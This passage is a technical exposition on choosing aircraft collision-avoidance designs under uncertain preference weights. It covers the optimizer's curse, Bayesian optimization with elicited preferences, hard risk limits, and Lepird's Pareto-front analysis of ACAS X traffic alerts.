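A fitted function of the right form can still overstate the value of the chosen design. *The optimizer's curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) showed that the option with the highest estimated value should on average turn out worse than its estimate, even if every estimate is unbiased. The team's estimate of w would be unbiased if, for example, the true value were 0.6 and the estimate were equally likely to be 0.48 or 0.72.

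| | Estimate 0.48 | Estimate 0.72 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated utility of A | −0.512 | −0.368 | −0.440 |
| Design chosen | C | D | |
| Its estimated utility | −0.436 | −0.352 | −0.394 |
| Its true utility | −0.520 | −0.460 | −0.490 |

For A, the errors cancel, so the average estimate equals the true utility. They don't cancel for the chosen design, because the team picks C when a low w overrates quiet designs and D when a high w overrates safe ones. *Valuing Winners* (2026) presents three ways to measure the overestimate. One compares the estimate with the true value of the chosen design, which gives 0.096 here. Another compares it with the true value of the best available design, A, which gives 0.046.

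If the utility estimates are unbiased, the estimate for the design that scores highest will, on average, be at least as high as that design's true utility. This is because its estimate is never lower than the estimate for the truly best design. It therefore averages at least the best design's true utility, and no design's true utility is higher than that. *Optimizer's Information Criterion* (2023) derives this bias from Jensen's inequality and relates it to overfitting in machine learning.

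Searching more designs makes the overestimate larger. If several designs are equally good and each estimate has an independent normal error with a standard deviation of 0.05, the estimate for the chosen design is too high by an average of 0.042 with three designs, 0.077 with ten and 0.125 with a hundred. In a 2007 correction to their simulation results, Smith and Winkler confirmed that the overestimate shrinks as the designs' true values move further apart. A long search usually ends among nearly tied designs, where the overestimate is largest.

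If the errors come from random variation in the simulation, the team can simulate the winning design again with new encounters and judge it only on those results. As Smith and Winkler recommend, the team can also pull each estimate towards the value it expected beforehand, and pull noisier estimates more strongly. A posterior mean does this automatically if the prior and the model are right.

Fresh data does not help if the model is wrong. In *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026) studied programs that assign refugees to cities and use a predictive model to estimate how many will find work. They built artificial data in which no assignment could beat a random one. The standard method still estimated gains of about 60%, in line with the 22–75% in published studies. This happened even though the model predicted held-out data accurately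 and the assignment was chosen and evaluated on separate data. Small errors in the model were harmless on the old assignments but mattered on the new ones that the optimiser picked. The result doesn't prove that the published gains were false, and one of the research groups has since produced estimates that don't depend on such a model.

An elicitation team is in a similar position when it uses the fitted function both to choose a design and to report how good that design is. But the team can ask the expert about the chosen design, which a refugee agency can't do for an assignment that never happened.

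### Searching with uncertain weights

A team with a posterior distribution can search for designs that would be good under a range of plausible utility functions, instead of giving the optimiser a single weight vector. Astudillo and Frazier (2019) do this in *Multi-attribute Bayesian optimization with interactive preference learning*, and let the expert choose among the designs at the end. Running a separate search for each plausible function soon takes too long when simulations are slow. Lepird adds that repeated searches with slightly different weights waste effort on the same bad regions, and that it is hard to know how far to change the weights each time.

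Astudillo and Frazier run one search instead. To score a candidate design, their main method:

1. draws a weight vector from the posterior, and plausible metric values for the candidate from a surrogate model;
2. calculates the candidate's utility with those weights, and the highest utility among the designs already simulated;
3. records the improvement, or zero if the candidate is no better;
4. repeats this many times and averages the results.

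The team simulates the candidate with the highest average. Suppose w is equally likely to be 0.45, 0.6 or 0.75, the team has simulated A and B, and it can predict the metrics of C and D exactly.

| w | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | −0.530 | −0.445 | **−0.415** | −0.595 |
| 0.60 | **−0.440** | −0.460 | −0.520 | −0.460 |
| 0.75 | −0.350 | −0.475 | −0.625 | **−0.325** |
| Average | **−0.440** | −0.460 | −0.520 | −0.460 |

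With w fixed at its mean of 0.6, neither C nor D improves on A, so the team would have no reason to simulate either. Averaged over w, the expected improvement is 0.010 for C and 0.008 for D. C's comes from the case where w is 0.45, in which C beats B by 0.030.

The same table shows the value of offering the expert a menu of designs. A, the best single design, has an expected utility of −0.440. This rises to −0.393 if the expert can choose from all four designs and picks correctly. The best menu of two is C and D, at −0.400, even though it leaves out A. The team should therefore compare whole menus instead of listing the designs with the highest average scores.

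Astudillo and Frazier tested the method on five problems with simulated experts who made no mistakes. It clearly beat random search and ParEGO, an established method that searches for the whole Pareto front. Learning from the expert's answers helped in four problems. It made no difference in the fifth, where the task was to place three ambulance bases to shorten response times, because one small group of designs was good for a wide range of weights.

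However, the researchers did not include a search with a single fitted utility function, the approach they set out to improve on. They also measured success by the best of all the simulated designs, which assumes the expert can always find it. Huber and colleagues found that a menu reduced regret when answers were noisy, but a person comparing dozens of designs on twelve metrics may well choose badly.

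### How sensitive the choice is to the weights

For a fixed list of designs, the team can calculate how much w can change before the choice does. The next table also shows the values of w for which each design comes within 0.03 of the best. The last column assumes a normal posterior for w with a mean of 0.62 and a standard deviation of 0.05.

| Design | Best when w is | Within 0.03 of the best when w is | Probability of being best |
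|---|---|---|---|
| C | below 0.500 | below 0.550 | under 1% |
| B | 0.500 to 0.571 | 0.450 to 0.614 | 16% |
| A | 0.571 to 0.667 | 0.529 to 0.767 | 66% |
| D | above 0.667 | above 0.570 | 18% |

A has a two in three chance of being the best design and a 96% chance of being within 0.03 of the best in utility. Anywhere between 0.52 and 0.72, choosing A loses at most 0.036, compared with 0.080 for D, 0.120 for B and 0.252 for C. A is therefore a robust choice, and so is rejecting C. The choice between A and D is less clear, but a mistake there would lose little utility.

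With twelve metrics, the team can't read such ranges from a table. Instead, it can draw a thousand weight vectors from the posterior, score every design with each, and record how often each design scores highest and how far it falls short of the best design otherwise. This accounts only for the uncertainty in the posterior. It doesn't detect bias in the answers, so if a poor display has pushed them away from a true w of 0.45, the team won't see that A falls 0.115 short of the best design.

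### Hard limits on risk

Under a weighted sum, a large enough reduction in alerts offsets any increase in risk. If w is 0.6, cutting the alert score by 0.3 offsets a 0.2 increase in the risk score, whether the risk score starts at 0.1 or at 0.8. The people on board didn't answer the comparison questions, and they may object to a design that exposes them to a high risk because it issues few alerts.

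A hard limit on the risk score prevents this. If the team rules out scores above 0.6, C is excluded and B is the best design for every w below 4/7. The limit also reduces the number of questions needed, because it no longer matters whether w is above or below 1/2. If the limit is 0.3, only A and D remain, and the team needs to know only whether w exceeds 2/3.

Regulators set such limits. Under the guidance to the European certification rule CS 25.1309, a catastrophic failure condition on a large aeroplane should have an average probability below one in a billion per flight hour, and no single failure may cause one. That limit applies to equipment failures, not to a collision avoidance system that works as designed but gives poor advice. The ACAS X team set its own minimum by requiring the system to do at least as well as TCAS on every metric.

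The optimiser can treat limits separately from preferences. Ahmadianshalchi, Belakaria and Doppa did this for electronic circuits in *Preference-Aware Constrained Multi-Objective Bayesian Optimization*. Most circuit designs violate some requirement, and only a slow simulation reveals which designs do. They fitted surrogate models to both the metrics and the requirements, and used the designer's weights only to steer the search among acceptable designs. If nobody knows the right limit, the team can elicit it too. In one of Astudillo and Frazier's tests, a simulated investor wanted the highest return within a limit on risk, and the method had to learn that limit from the investor's choices.

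A hard limit also sets an exchange rate between risk and alerts, sometimes an extreme one. Suppose the limit on risk is 0.5, so the team has to reject a design at (0.51, 0.05) in favour of B at (0.5, 0.4). That decision makes sense only if 0.01 of risk outweighs 0.35 of alerts, which means a unit of risk is more than 35 times as bad as a unit of alerts. Just below the limit, the same team may treat a unit of risk as only 1.5 times as bad. Few experts would defend that jump if they saw it as a choice between two designs.

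Strict priority is more extreme still. A team that minimises risk first and uses alerts only to break ties will choose D over A, and would accept any number of extra alerts for a slightly safer design. Simulated rates hardly ever tie exactly, so the alert rate would almost never affect the choice. Two designs with near-collision rates of 2.227 and 2.228 in a million might differ only by chance, but the team would choose the first even if it alerted twice as often.

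The British Health and Safety Executive combines limits with trade-offs. Its guidance treats a member of the public's yearly risk of death as unacceptable in almost all circumstances if it is above about 1 in 10,000, and as broadly acceptable if it is below about 1 in a million. Between those levels, an operator must reduce the risk unless the cost would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. A safety team could likewise set a limit that few designs come near, and use the utility function to choose among the designs that meet it.

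The limit must apply to the true risk, which the team only estimates. The optimiser often returns designs whose estimated risk is right at the limit. If the limit is 0.5 and the estimate has a standard error of 0.02, the true risk of a design estimated at 0.5 has about an even chance of exceeding the limit. To reduce that chance to 5%, the team should require an estimate below 0.467. It needs a wider margin if it picked the design from many candidates, because the design may have passed only because its risk was underestimated.

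### Preferences in a safety-critical controller

In *Safety-Aware Preference-Based Learning for Safety-Critical Control*, Cosner, Tucker and colleagues (2021) tuned a controller that keeps a four-legged robot away from obstacles. The controller uses a *control barrier function*, which is positive when the robot is at a safe distance and negative when it is too close. The controller follows the planned route but changes any command that would make this function fall too fast. Four parameters determine how cautious the controller is.

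The researchers could prove the robot safe if they set two of the parameters for the worst possible measurement errors. With such a conservative setting, the simulated robot stayed safe but failed to advance towards its goal. They therefore asked a user to compare the robot's behaviour under different settings and to label each setting "safe" or "unsafe". They fitted a Gaussian process to both kinds of answer, assuming that every unsafe setting has a lower utility than every safe one. This assumption gives safety strict priority, but only as the user perceives it. The search avoided settings that the model predicted to be unsafe.

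The user judged three settings per round, over 30 rounds in simulation, seven in a laboratory and three outdoors. With the chosen settings, the robot passed between the obstacles, with minor safety violations in simulation. The researchers then tried the final setting on other arrangements of obstacles.

*POLAR* (2022), which presents software for this kind of tuning, describes the quadruped study as preserving safety guarantees, a stronger claim than the original result supports. Cosner and colleagues wrote that they had relaxed the requirements of the provably safe controller, and they treated unsafe settings as undesirable rather than catastrophic. These choices may be acceptable for a slow robot in a laboratory. An aircraft team can use the same approach in simulation, where a collision harms nobody, but a user's impression of safety can't replace a limit on the measured collision rate,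 because near-collisions are so rare that an expert could watch thousands of encounters without seeing one.

### Checks before adoption

The team can start by testing the fitted function on answers it held back from the fitting, including some about designs close to the one it intends to adopt. A function can fit every answer about the original designs and still fail elsewhere, as the new design at (0.78, 0.02) showed.

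Next, the team can translate the weights into plain units and ask the expert to review them. Suppose a risk score of 1 means 20 near-collisions a year across the fleet and an alert score of 1 means 100,000 needless alerts.

| w | Needless alerts worth accepting to prevent one near-collision |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 5,000 |
| 4/7 | 6,667 |
| 0.62 | 8,158 |
| 2/3 | 10,000 |

An expert may not know whether 8,158 is right, but A is the best of the four designs for any figure between 6,667 and 10,000. If the expert says they could justify at most 500, there is a problem with the questions, the fit or the scaling. A smaller disagreement is less worrying, because people tend to give more weight to the most important attribute when they choose than when they name an amount. If the marginal functions are curved, the exchange rate varies, and the team should calculate it at the chosen design.

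Finally, the expert should compare the chosen design with the best earlier ones, without knowing which is which. The comparison should also include designs that were hard to separate in the sensitivity analysis, such as A and D. The expert's answers don't depend on the fitted function, so they test the decision itself. If the expert prefers an earlier design, the team can add that answer to the data, refit the weights and continue the search.

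### When the team can skip elicitation

Lepird mapped the Pareto front for the traffic alerts of ACAS X without fitting a utility function. The two main metrics were the number of traffic alerts and the number of *surprise* instructions, meaning instructions that did not follow a traffic alert given at least six seconds earlier.

Mapping was feasible because evaluation was fast. FAA experts confirmed that these metrics hardly depend on how pilots respond to traffic alerts. Lepird could therefore simulate the flights once, store the values that the alerting logic uses, and replay them with different thresholds. This cut the time per encounter from 0.25 seconds to about 17 microseconds.

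He used a genetic algorithm called NSGA-II. In each generation, it ranks designs by how close they are to the current Pareto front, keeps the best, and favors those that fill gaps in the front. With 100 designs per generation, 50 generations took about 40 minutes on 100,000 encounters.

The front showed that ACAS X was worse than TCAS, the system it was meant to replace. ACAS X risked three times as many surprises as TCAS when it issued the same number of traffic alerts, and it needed twice as many traffic alerts to match TCAS on surprises. A week-long exhaustive search gave similar results, so the genetic algorithm was not the cause.

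Lepird then plotted when the system would alert as two level aircraft flew directly at each other. If the aircraft were at the same altitude, there was a gap in the traffic alerts about 25 seconds before the closest approach. The logic issued a traffic alert only if staying silent looked bad enough and some instruction looked nearly as good as silence. In the gap, silence looked bad, but every instruction looked worse because the system could not yet determine which aircraft should climb. That uncertainty justified delaying an instruction, but not a warning. Lepird changed the "and" to "or", which filled the gap and also removed some unnecessary alerts elsewhere.

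After Lepird repeated the search, some designs beat TCAS on both metrics. FAA experts chose one from the new Pareto front, and Lepird adjusted the remaining threshold by hand.

| Metric | TCAS | ACAS X | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic alerts | 1,224 | 1,056 | 14% |
| Surprise instructions | 13 | 13 | 0% |
| Traffic alerts that stopped and restarted | 31 | 11 | 65% |
| Average duration of a traffic alert, seconds | 24.33 | 22.86 | 6% |

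The comparison with TCAS revealed the fault. Better weights could not have corrected it, because any weights would have selected a design from the same poor front. The experts still had to make a trade-off, but with two metrics they could pick a point on a curve.

Lepird planned for FAA experts to review the new alerts encounter by encounter, since pilots may want some alerts that the search removed. The logic also covered only the last 40 seconds before the closest approach, so any instruction given more than 34 seconds before that point would still be a surprise.
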